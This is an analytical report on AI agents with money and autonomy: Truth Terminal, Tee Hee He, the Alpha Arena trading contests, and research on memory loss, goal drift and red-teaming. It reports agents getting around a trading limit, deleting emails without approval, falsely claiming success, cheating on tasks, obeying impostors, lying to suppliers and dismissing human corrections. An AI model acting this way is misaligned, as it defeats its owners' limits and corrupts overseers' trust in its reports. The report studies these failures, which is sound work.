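In The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, Ayrey says that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he does not insert messages into its prompts. In the CIP interview he describes his part differently: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions." A branch is one of the many ways a language model can continue the same text, and Ayrey chose which ones to pursue. IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* adds that he approved the bot's posts and decided whom it interacted with. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley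 investors shell out $50,000* likewise says that he reviewed posts and released some of them. In his interview for *Slop World*, Ayrey mentioned "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". By then he had built a filter to reduce the bot's contact with cryptocurrency promoters.

These accounts are compatible, because the model could have written every word while Ayrey decided which words the public saw. That decision can greatly change how often a topic appears. If one draft in twenty mentions a certain topic and a person chooses among ten drafts for each post, the chance that at least one draft mentions it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Someone who likes the topic could therefore make it about eight times as common without writing anything, and someone who dislikes it could keep it out.

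Truth Terminal showed hardly any sign of autonomy with the money. Ayrey told The Defiant that he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. amistrongeryet presumes that Ayrey also created the wallet, since the bot could only post on X. Ayrey disclosed that he owned 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000, and said he had not traded any. Whatever his intentions, he had a financial stake in the subject of the posts he selected. The bot also got credit for a GOAT website and domain name that it had not set up, according to Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website*.

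A viral post at the time made the more alarming claim that the model had manipulated people into giving it resources. The claim has some merit, because GOAT would not exist without the bot's posts. But the people who sent it coins wanted promotion, and they kept prompting the bot until they got it. In the CIP interview, Ayrey himself wondered whether the agent was in the model, the bot, or the ideas that led people to make coins. IBM's term "semi-autonomous" fairly describes the bot's posting but overstates its autonomy over the money.

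### Tee Hee He: locking the humans out

Nous Research, working with people from Teleport and Flashbots, thought that no statement by Ayrey could settle the matter, because an operator who has the password can always post in the bot's name, and no one can check a promise not to. They called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. In response, they built Tee Hee He, a bot with its own X account and ether wallet, and no human had the passwords or keys to either.

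It ran in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter while a program is running. The handover went as follows:

1. The developers gave the program the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, generated a new password inside the protected area and changed it.
2. It logged in to X and changed that password too. It then switched the X account to the email address it now controlled, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
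3. Immediately after the password reset, the hardware issued a signed certificate containing the account's name and a hash, a short code calculated from the software that was running. Anyone could calculate the hash of the published code and compare the two.
4. The program obtained an access token, which let it post without going through the browser. It then posted every 30 minutes.

The wallet was simpler. The program generated the private key inside the protected area and never sent it out.

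If the certificate is genuine and the code does what the developers say, only the program could log in to the account and post. That is far better evidence than the timing of posts, which was all Li had for detecting human influence on Moltbook. But the proof depends on outsiders checking it, and the developers' announcement still has "TODO" in place of some links to the certificate and software, although it links to the published measurement at the end.

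It also covers only part of what people mean by autonomy. The model ran outside the protected area, on a service called OpenRouter, which the developers say they trusted to run their queries faithfully. A dishonest provider could have returned any text, and the bot would have posted it. The developers could still switch off the machine, and the program released the passwords to them after seven days.

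A certificate can show that a bot is running the prompt in its published code, but not that the prompt's author left the bot free to choose its subjects. A program instructed to praise a certain coin every 30 minutes would pass the same test. Locked hardware also does not protect a bot from what it reads. If Truth Terminal had run on such hardware, Ayrey could not have chosen among its drafts, but his training data would still have shaped them, and traders could still have coaxed it into endorsing GOAT. In October 2024 he complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". Without someone to hold those drafts back, the account would probably have posted them.

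Freysa's developers adopted similar hardware and tried to keep some human control. onchainlu describes a system in which the agent holds its own keys and a committee can approve changes to its software at scheduled times. People still pay for the agent's access to a model. The design protects the keys from theft and from the agent's own developers, but it doesn't stop someone from persuading the agent to use the keys on their behalf, as the winner of the first game did.

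## Alpha Arena: language models trading with real money

The models in Alpha Arena had to earn money by trading, whereas Freysa only had to keep the money it held and Truth Terminal grew rich from gifts. Nof1, a start-up that studies AI in financial markets, ran the contest's first season from 18 October to 3 November 2025. It gave $10,000 each to OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The six traded without human help and together lost $16,829 of their $60,000.

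Nof1 wanted a test that developers can't train their models to pass, and future prices can't be in the training data. A trading account also gives a precise score, but over 17 days luck can affect that score much more than skill.

### Perpetual futures and leverage

The models traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. A perpetual future is a contract that follows the price of a coin and never expires. Traders can go long to gain when the price rises or short to gain when it falls.

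Traders put up only part of a position's value, called the margin. Leverage is the size of the position divided by the margin. At 20 times leverage, $1,000 controls $20,000 of Bitcoin, so a 5% rise doubles the $1,000 and a 5% fall wipes it out. The exchange liquidates, or forcibly closes, a losing position shortly before that point.

### What a model saw every few minutes

According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the software called each model every two to three minutes with the same prompt template. The prompt listed recent prices and trading volumes for six coins and indicators calculated from them, such as moving averages. It also listed the model's cash, open positions and total return. Separate instructions, which Nof1 kept private, covered fees, position sizes and answer format.

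The model could open a long or short position, hold, or close. To open a position, it had to name the coin, quantity and leverage. It also had to give a price for taking profit, a price for cutting the loss (the stop), a condition that would void the plan, a short justification and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The models had no news, no tools and no record of their earlier decisions. Only the list of open positions, with the exit plan for each, carried over from one call to the next.

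Nof1 published one of Claude's trades in full. On 19 October, Claude had $10,259 in its account and was already making money on another coin. It wrote "Selective approach recommended" and bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20x leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, or six and a half times the account. Claude set its profit target at $111,000 and its stop at $106,361, where it would lose about $1,000. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, it chose to hold 443 times. Bitcoin then reached the target, and the position closed automatically with a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

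Nof1 presents this as a model sticking to its plan, but the bet put a tenth of the account at risk. The target was $2,974 above the purchase price and the stop $1,665 below it, so a trader would need to win about 36% of such bets to break even before fees. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the six models' win rates between 25% and 30%. A trader who wins 30% of the time has a 17% chance of losing the next five bets, and losing a tenth of the account each time would shrink it by 41%.

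### The final balances

The final balances below are calculated from the profits and losses reported in Protos. The other columns come from Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025), which recorded the standings three days before the competition ended.

| Model | Balance on 31 October | Final balance | Average leverage | Fees to 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $13,121 | $12,232 | 16.7 | $1,565 |
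| DeepSeek V3.1 | $14,764 | $10,489 | 12.9 | $568 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $8,835 | $6,919 | 12.3 | $482 |
| Grok 4 | $6,119 | $5,469 | 12.7 | $329 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $3,307 | $4,329 | 14.3 | $1,284 |
| GPT-5 | $2,473 | $3,733 | 17.2 | $498 |

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different balances for the four losers. Its balance of $4,126 for GPT-5 would be a 59% loss, but Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a loss of more than 62%, which is consistent with Protos's figure.

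The standings depended heavily on the closing date. Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money by 27 October. DeepSeek was leading on 31 October, when Datawallet credited it with managing risk "with surgical precision", but it lost $4,275 in the last three days. GPT-5 gained 51% in those three days but still came last.

Fees came to at least $4,862, or 29% of the combined loss. Qwen paid the most, $1,654, and won anyway.

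### Trading styles and small changes to the prompt

Nof1 cares more about how the models traded than about which one won. In its trial runs and the first season, Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini went short much more often than the others, and Claude hardly ever did. Grok held its positions longest in the trials. Gemini traded most and more often abandoned its exit plans. Over the season it made 238 trades, while Claude made 38. Qwen took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's.

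Qwen also reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. Nof1 found that confidence seemed unrelated to results, even though its prompt tied the size of each position to the model's confidence score.

Small changes in prompt wording had large effects. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in reverse even though notes explained the order. When the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, some models hesitated. Models also had trouble following their own plans. GPT-5 wrote an exit condition and was later unsure how to apply it. A small Qwen model planned to sell after a 0.5% gain, miscalculated the price, noticed the error and then kept the position instead of taking its profit.

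One trial version allowed no more than three holds in a row. Nof1 tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose internal reasoning included complaints about the limit. The model then got around the limit without breaking it by issuing a command to set a new trading plan, giving a neutral explanation for it and going back to holding.

Nof1's instructions also shaped the models' trading styles. In early trials the models traded so often that fees consumed their small gains, so Nof1 told them to take fewer, larger positions and allowed leverage. The behaviour Nof1 calls default came after many rounds of prompt changes.

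### Season 1.5

Nof1 moved to US technology stocks for its next round, which ended on 3 December 2025. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes four two-week contests among eight models, each of which started every contest with $10,000. The first three contests described here tested trading on a variety of signals, defensive trading and trading with high leverage. In the other, the models could see their rivals' performance. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their $320,000.

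The winner was xAI's Grok 4.20, which had entered as an unnamed "Mystery Model". Aigazine, a weak source, says Grok 4.20 was the only model to make money in all four contests. If so, the other seven models made a profit in two of their 28 attempts. Grok 4.20 earned between 0.48% and 3.66% in three contests and 12.11% overall, so most of its gain must have come from the other, in which it could see its rivals' results.

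Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1, the only models to make money in the first season, entered again. Shortly after the close, their accounts stood at $5,953 and $5,940, according to Aigazine. The assets and prompts had changed, so this wasn't an exact repeat of the first season, but the results give no sign that the models' earlier profits came from lasting skill.

In May 2026, Nof1 was still preparing a second season, in which the models would have web search and more data. Its founder, Jay Azhang, says that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated scaffold around them. The results support his view that the models can't make money alone. He has a commercial interest in saying they need a scaffold, since Nof1's business is software that helps people build trading agents.

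### How long a trading record must be

The usual measure of trading skill is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A trader whose true average return is 10 percentage points a year above the safe asset's, with a standard deviation of 20 points in yearly returns, has a Sharpe ratio of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5.

Over 17 days, a 10% annual advantage is worth 10% × 17/365, or about 0.47%, which is $47 on a $10,000 account. Random swings grow with the square root of time, so with 20% annual volatility, their standard deviation over the same period is 20% × √(17/365), or about 4.3%. That is $432, about nine times the gain from skill.

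After T years, a trader with Sharpe ratio S can expect a return S × √T standard deviations above zero. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, so a typical record needs (1.96 ÷ S)² years. The trader has only a 50% chance of reaching the threshold by then, because luck is as likely to lower the return as to raise it. An 80% chance takes about twice as long.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an even chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
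|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9 to pass in 17 days. The formula assumes that daily returns are independent, but in real markets they usually aren't fully independent.

Recording prices more often, even every three minutes, doesn't make 17 days of trading better evidence about the average return. If we split the record into n equal periods, the advantage in each is n times smaller and the random swing is √n times smaller, so the ratio of advantage to swing is √n times smaller. Averaging over the n periods makes that ratio √n times larger, which brings it back to its original value.

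Leverage doesn't make skill easier to distinguish from luck, although Nof1 argues that it speeds up feedback. It multiplies a trader's advantage and the swings in returns equally, so it doesn't change the Sharpe ratio, apart from the effects of added fees and the risk of liquidation. If Bitcoin's yearly volatility is 50% (an assumed figure), an account that always held 6.5 times its value in Bitcoin would have a standard deviation of about 70% over 17 days, so gains of 22% and losses of 63% are unremarkable.

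Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, tested this by simulating a trader who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the simulations did as well as the best model had done in late October. Ross notes that this misses the usual 5% threshold, but the case for skill is even weaker because the best model was the best of six. If one random trader has a 10% chance of doing that well, the chance that at least one of six independent traders does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The models weren't fully independent, which lowers the figure somewhat. By the end, the real balances looked no better than random ones.

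Running a model on past prices can't lengthen its trading record, because the model may already know what happened. Waiting for a longer record doesn't work well either, because few developers keep selling the same model for four years, let alone fifteen.

### Currencies, stocks and 3,505 vaults

The University of Hong Kong ran a longer contest, described in its business school's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index on live prices from April 2026. After six weeks, the results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen3.5 Plus to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek V3.2. The announcement credits Kimi K2.5 with the strongest return, which contradicts its own ranking.

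That range is about what chance would produce. If ten traders have no skill and each account has a standard deviation of 8% over six weeks, the best and the worst will on average end up 25 points apart. Luck would also explain why the ranking doesn't match the university's earlier tests of reasoning, though the university concludes that markets demand something those tests miss.

Comparing agents with a simple strategy is more informative than ranking them against each other. The obvious choice is buy and hold, which means buying a broad portfolio once and leaving it alone. An agent can beat buy and hold just by taking more risk, so investors split a return into beta, the part that comes from moving with the market, and alpha, the part left over. If the market rises 10% and an agent with a beta of 1.5, meaning it moves 1.5 times as much as the market, earns 15%, its alpha is zero.

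*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six agents on large US stocks and prevented them from using knowledge of the future. Some beat SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, but no run had a statistically significant alpha. The agents earned as much without news headlines as with them, and a single one-year run was too short to tell most models apart. The test even favoured the agents, because they chose among today's 56 largest companies, which became the largest by doing well.

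*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. Its simulated account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%, but the account also had a larger drop during that period. A standard deviation of 25 percentage points in yearly return relative to SPY is plausible for a portfolio that chases rising stocks. At that level, a 20-point lead after 170 days is only 1.2 standard deviations above zero. The gain is also hard to attribute to the language models, because fixed rules could take over from them. In replays, always keeping the same share in cash earned about as much as letting the models' opinions set that share.

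The largest test with real money was *DX Terminal Pro*, which ran in February and March 2026. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), users funded 3,505 agents that traded 12 memecoins for 21 days. All ran on the same Qwen model, and the software called each agent about every 14 minutes. As a group, they showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. A second group of agents, trading mostly simulated money, lost money and trailed its benchmark that summer.

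### Is the behaviour more reliable than the profits?

Nof1's best defence of the contests is that they reveal how models behave, whatever happens to their balances. This is reasonable, since each model made roughly 10,000 decisions in the first season, and a tendency to go short can be detected much sooner than an ability to predict prices. But far fewer of those decisions were independent. Claude's 443 consecutive holds, for example, amount to little more than one choice.

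Some of the models' trading habits recurred in different contests, which makes them more convincing. After Season 1.5, in which the models traded stocks, Azhang still described Claude as preferring long positions, Gemini as willing to short and Qwen as comfortable with high leverage. Grok models traded relatively little in Nof1's trials, in the contest that Grok 4.20 won (158 trades, against Qwen's 1,418) and in Hong Kong (about 200). Claude's trade count varied much more, from 38 by Sonnet 4.5 in the first season to more than 1,000 by Opus 4.6 in Hong Kong. The newer model, the different prompt or the longer contest could explain the increase.

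The 3,505 agents all used the same model, and *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* concludes that the software around it, including the settings available to users, determined how they behaved. A company choosing a model by how much risk it takes would therefore learn little from Alpha Arena unless it used similar software around the model.

It takes less evidence to show that a model can fail to follow rules. One log is enough to show that a model can get around a limit on holding, and an operator can then move the limit into the software. Nof1's single example doesn't show how often this would happen.

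### When many agents trade alike

Entrants sometimes held much the same positions. CCN's *Best AI for Crypto Profits* (2025) reports that after two days DeepSeek was long on all six coins, with positions worth about $73,000 on an account of $14,038, and that Grok's positions were similar. Because both models were betting on the same rise, their results are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Their gains shrank together when the market turned at the end of October.

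The accounts were public, so outsiders could copy a model's trades, and Datawallet published instructions for doing this automatically. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, argued that a strategy works best when nobody else uses it, but conceded that enough people following one model could move prices by themselves. The model would then look right for a while, but the last people to copy it would lose money.

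The greater danger is that many accounts would exit at the same price. Suppose a thousand accounts had copied Claude's Bitcoin trade, including the stop at $106,361. If the price had fallen to that level, they would all have tried to sell at once, for a total of 620 bitcoins worth about $66 million. That could have pushed the price down to the next group of stops, or to the level at which the exchange liquidates leveraged accounts, and those sales would have pushed it down further.

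HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid*, a Thai news summary, describes this risk in TradingAgents, open-source trading software with 124,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many bots built on it use the same models and data. Stars are bookmarks, so probably far fewer people trade with it. But automated trading has gone wrong quickly before, as when the firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. In October 2025, exchanges liquidated $19 billion of cryptocurrency positions in less than a day.

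Crowding also limits what people can learn about the best agents from public contests. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, said in 2026 that no AI trading bot he tracked had shown a lasting advantage. He expects anyone who finds one to keep quiet about it, because a strategy earns less once others copy it.

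## Failures that recur: lost memory, false beliefs and giving way to pressure

Unlike the models in Alpha Arena, which kept no notes, most of the other agents worked for weeks from summaries and notes that could mislead them. Many also dealt with people who wanted something from them. A few mechanisms can explain many of their failures, including those of an agent managing a store that forgot its own staff handbook and an agent running an office shop that gave away a PlayStation. Researchers tested several of these mechanisms under controlled conditions in 2025 and 2026.

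### How a summary loses a rule

Context rot can weaken a rule while it is still in the context window. *Slipstream* (2026) cites drops in accuracy of 14% to 85% as the text grows, even with all the relevant information present. Compaction may remove the rule altogether by leaving it out of the summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) treats these as separate problems. Clearer wording may help a model notice a rule in a long text, but it can't restore one that the summary left out.

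*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rules disappeared from summaries while agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch. The first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't go online, and write your own implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although the prompt for writing summaries asked for constraints that should persist.

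The first summary lost 31% of the rules, and 36% of the rules survived the tenth. If every summary had lost 31% of the remaining rules, fewer than 3% would have survived. More survived probably in part because some models keep the rules nearly every time while others lose them almost at once. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73.

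The team also extracted 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets what to build can look at the half-finished program, but the program won't show that someone asked it to leave certain files alone. Scaffolds usually supply the operator's standing prompt again after each summary, so agents are most likely to lose rules that arrive later, such as a customer's instruction or a handbook the agent wrote itself.

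An agent can break a rule more often once it loses that rule from memory. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Before its context was compacted into a summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary left it out. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, and the rates for the best commercial models may be lower.

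Bad conduct does not always come from a missing rule, though. In the program-building test, agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary.

### One false note through three wakes

Notes can also preserve things that were never true. In an invented example, an agent orders milk for a café and wakes once a day.

| Wake | What the agent reads | What happens | What it writes down |
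|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | No notes about the dairy | It leaves a digit out of the postcode, and the order form rejects the order | "Dairy site rejected order, may be down" |
| Tuesday | Monday's note | It makes the same typing error, and the form rejects the order again | "Dairy site unreliable, failed twice" |
| Wednesday | Tuesday's note | It doesn't open the site, buys milk elsewhere for 40% more and warns the agent at a second café | "Dairy can't deliver, use other supplier" |

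By Wednesday the word "may" is gone, and the error can no longer be found because no note mentions the postcode. The second agent now has the claim in its own memory, so if the first agent later asks whether anyone else has had trouble with the dairy, the answer will look like confirmation.

*KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for a wrong claim surviving each time a model rewrites its memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an old error that affects behaviour, as when the agent skips the site on Wednesday, from an error that ends up in a new general lesson, as when Tuesday's note calls the site unreliable. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents that learned from their own stored records did worse from the start than agents that received corrected ones.

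Asking the agent to check its own notes is an unreliable way to catch errors. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), models graded their own answers before storing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The café agent's repeated checks are not independent, because on Tuesday it can already see Monday's explanation. Three independent checks at GPT-5.4's rate would miss only about 7% of errors (0.41³).

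Kozobarich reports that agents in the AI Village spent a day searching for a document they had made up. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents treated the correction as gaslighting and cited their logs, though these recorded only the search itself. A later history of the Village praised them because they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

### When agents confirm one another

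In another Village episode, the agents played a game in which a die roll secretly made some of them saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped log, but other agents could not find the message and began to doubt the evidence. The agent that had first noticed the announcement apologised for spreading unverified information.

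Controlled experiments suggest why agreement among agents is poor evidence. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents pooled partial evidence to work out a fact. They succeeded when every agent was honest, but one deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence severely hurt their performance, and honest agents kept repeating its claims after it had left. Adding observers without evidence of their own made the groups less confident in the false answer but no better at finding the true one.

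*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) examined what gets a claim into a memory that several agents share. Having what looked like a second source mattered more than whether the claim was true, even when that source was an exact copy of the first. The café agents could go wrong in this way, since the second agent's note about the dairy only copies the first agent's warning. Labeling each note as seen firsthand or heard from another agent would expose the problem.

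### Drift away from a goal

An agent can also abandon a goal that is still in its prompt. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. The agents then received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to switch. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. A fall from 90% to 30% gives a score of 0.6.

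The four models, all from 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given profit as the goal and a plain prompt. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. In a harder version, agents had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to another. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

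The team then tested whether the length of the text caused the drift. Drift mostly disappeared when they replaced the temporary phase with a single repeated token, but increased when they replaced the agents' earlier replies with gibberish. The more likely cause is that a model continues whatever pattern of behaviour is in its own record. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

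A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift in newer models over 30 steps of the same pressure. They then had these models continue for ten steps from the record of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently here, but only GPT-5.1 did so in all the team's tests.

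This result matters for long field experiments because operators often replace the model partway through and keep the old notes, so the new model may pick up the old one's habits. The effect could be weaker in a shop than in the test, where the new model received a full transcript rather than a short memory file. It also varied in a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room. On the other hand, the effect could be stronger in a shop because an agent there takes thousands of steps, while the tests lasted about 40.

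### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under pressure from people, instead of the prepared messages that the fund managers faced. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents running on OpenClaw, four using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a virtual computer, an email account, access to a chat server, a memory it could rewrite and an owner whose interests it was meant to serve. The paper describes eleven cases, nearly all of them failures, and five further attempts that the agents resisted.

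| Kind of failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Obeying people other than the owner | An agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails |
| Revealing secrets indirectly | An agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, then passed on the whole email that contained it |
| Accepting a false identity | An agent caught an impostor in one chat channel and obeyed the same person in another |
| Taking rules from an outsider's document | An agent followed rules that a non-owner kept editing, and tried to shut down other agents |
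| Overreacting | An agent disabled its owner's email set-up to protect a stranger's secret |
| Reporting false success | The same agent claimed to have deleted the secret, which was still in the mailbox |
| Working without end | Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days |

The agents were better at refusing requests that looked like attacks. One rejected more than 14 attempts to claim authority with fake system messages, and a request to forge the sender of an email also failed. The requests that succeeded mostly looked like ordinary pleas for help.

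Training for helpfulness may partly explain why agents give way to pressure. One agent had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them complained, rejected every remedy the agent offered and demanded more. The agent deleted names from its memory, showed some of its files and agreed to leave the server, refusing only to erase its whole memory. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training to respond to people's distress gave the complainant this leverage. Arike and colleagues noticed while writing their messages that pressure worked best when it appealed to an agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. Neither team tested the effect of the training. Training for helpfulness can't be the whole explanation, since agents in Vending-Bench lied to suppliers and refused refunds when the prompt told them to maximise money.

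Agents also have no reliable way to tell who has authority. A model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's message and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens. The prompt can name the owner, but the model can't verify who wrote a given message. According to Shapira and colleagues, agents tend to satisfy whoever writes most urgently, most recently or most forcefully.

One agent often faces many people, and each of them can try more than once. Suppose 70 people make five attempts each, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁵⁰, or 97%. To keep that chance below 5%, the agent would have to fall for fewer than about one attempt in 6,800. People also tell each other what nearly worked, while an agent may begin a new conversation with no record of the last one. In the two-week study, several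 researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but it wasn't designed to estimate how often. The software was an early version with faulty timers, and the study had no human comparison group, although human assistants fall for impostors too. The results also can't be used to rank the two models, because researchers did not put the same requests to every agent.

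### Which remedies helped

| Remedy | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the rule after the summary | Unapproved deletions fell from 30 sessions in 100 to 13 | Wang and colleagues |
| Storing users' rules separately from the summary | More than 90% of rules survived, against an average of 17% with ordinary summaries | Wang and colleagues |
| Saving the full history to a file | No gain over an ordinary summary, and a lower score for GPT-5.3-Codex on one test | Salle and colleagues |
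| A checklist before quoting a price | Realistic prices and delivery dates, but no comparison run | Anthropic |
| A manager agent on the same model | Fewer discounts, more refunds and store credits | Anthropic |

The best results came from steps that did not depend on the model's judgment at the time. A separate list of rules goes back into the context window after every summary, whether or not the model would have looked for it. A saved history helps only if the agent opens the file, and agents in the AI Village seldom search their records. Fixed procedures also depend less on the model's judgment, especially if software enforces them, as with a spending limit, but the operator has to foresee the problem.

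A second agent helps if it knows something the first doesn't. In the two-week study, one Claude agent refused a researcher's request to move a file and the other complied. In a shared channel, the first pointed out that the researcher had made the same series of requests to both, and the second agreed to be stricter. But when an email claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, both agents checked by asking the owner on one of those accounts. They correctly concluded that the claim was false, and each took the other's agreement as extra assurance. If the claim had been true, their check would have failed. The manager in Anthropic's shop, which shared the shopkeeper's model, had a similar problem.

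Operators can also intervene when agents stop too early. According to Kozobarich, Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes before the end of a Village session after promising to make progress. Sage added automatic reminders, but the agent resumed work only after repeated ones.

### What newer models have and haven't fixed

Some failures are rarer with newer models. Agents in the simulated shop no longer routinely break down over a late delivery, and models from 2025 resisted pressure that models from 2024 gave in to. Crude forgeries may also work less often. One fooled the newsroom shop's agent in 2025, while Fortune's conference agent rejected another in 2026, though the two agents had different scaffolds.

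Other failures are not consistently less common in newer models. GPT-5.4 came out a month after Claude Opus 4.6, yet its summaries lost more than three times as many rules. GPT-5.4 also approved more of its own wrong answers than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's agent still lost track of orders when dozens arrived together. The newest models in the controlled studies date from early 2026, and their successors may do better in all these areas.

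Better models alone probably won't solve the problem of authority. A more capable model may become more suspicious of strangers, but it still receives instructions and other text in the same form, which Shapira and colleagues regard as a structural weakness. An operator can reduce the risk by having the software check the sender's account number, which stays the same when someone changes their display name. This works on a single chat platform but is harder for an agent that also takes phone calls and answers email.

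## How much humans contributed, and what a single run can show

People worked alongside every agent in these cases, so its results partly reflect their work. People signed the San Francisco store's lease, wrote Luna's instructions and prompted Luna before it recommended the dismissal, although Fortune reports that Petersson describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human "decision-makers". A fair assessment of an agent has to separate its contribution from theirs. It also has to allow for luck, because most of these agents ran only once.

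### Where people come in

People give much of their help before the agent starts, because someone has to sign contracts, open accounts and connect the tools. For their App Store test, Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight hours and $50 preparing the computer, accounts and logging, and did two trial runs to find faults in the scaffold. The agent then took 45 minutes to build and submit the app.

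The wording of the prompt matters too. Nof1 rewrote its trading prompts over many rounds before the first season of Alpha Arena. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would judge it on how often it asked for help it didn't need. They suspect this wording encouraged the agent to make up the phone number it gave Apple.

People also help while the agent is running. The first office shopkeeper could ask people at Andon Labs for advice for free. Its successor couldn't make payments, so a person saw every purchase before it went through. Anthropic also thanks two people for "some sales advice" but doesn't say what the advice was or who received it. At the café, baristas make the coffee and catch Mona's ordering mistakes. Truth Terminal's creator chose which of its drafts to post. Viewers of the AI Village gave money and told agents about tools they had overlooked.

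After a run, someone chooses which events to publish. Willison observes that Andon Labs' experiments "often throw out amusing anecdotes", and the 120 eggs are one example. As a hypothetical example, if Mona placed 200 orders in a month and five were absurd, most readers would hear mainly about those five.

| Case | Human help that the operator or press disclosed | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | Andon Labs restocked it, played the wholesaler and answered questions | How often the agent asked for advice, and what it got |
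| Office shop, second phase | A person checked purchases, and staff got the agents out of trouble | How many purchases people stopped or changed |
| Newsroom shop | Joanna Stern stocked it and, in the first version, approved purchases | Which of several simultaneous changes made the second version stricter at first |
| Andon Market | Founders signed the lease, staff approve large purchases, a person prompted the review before the dismissal | A full record of approvals, refusals and prompts |
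| Andon Café | Baristas serve customers and correct orders | How often Andon Labs' own staff step in |
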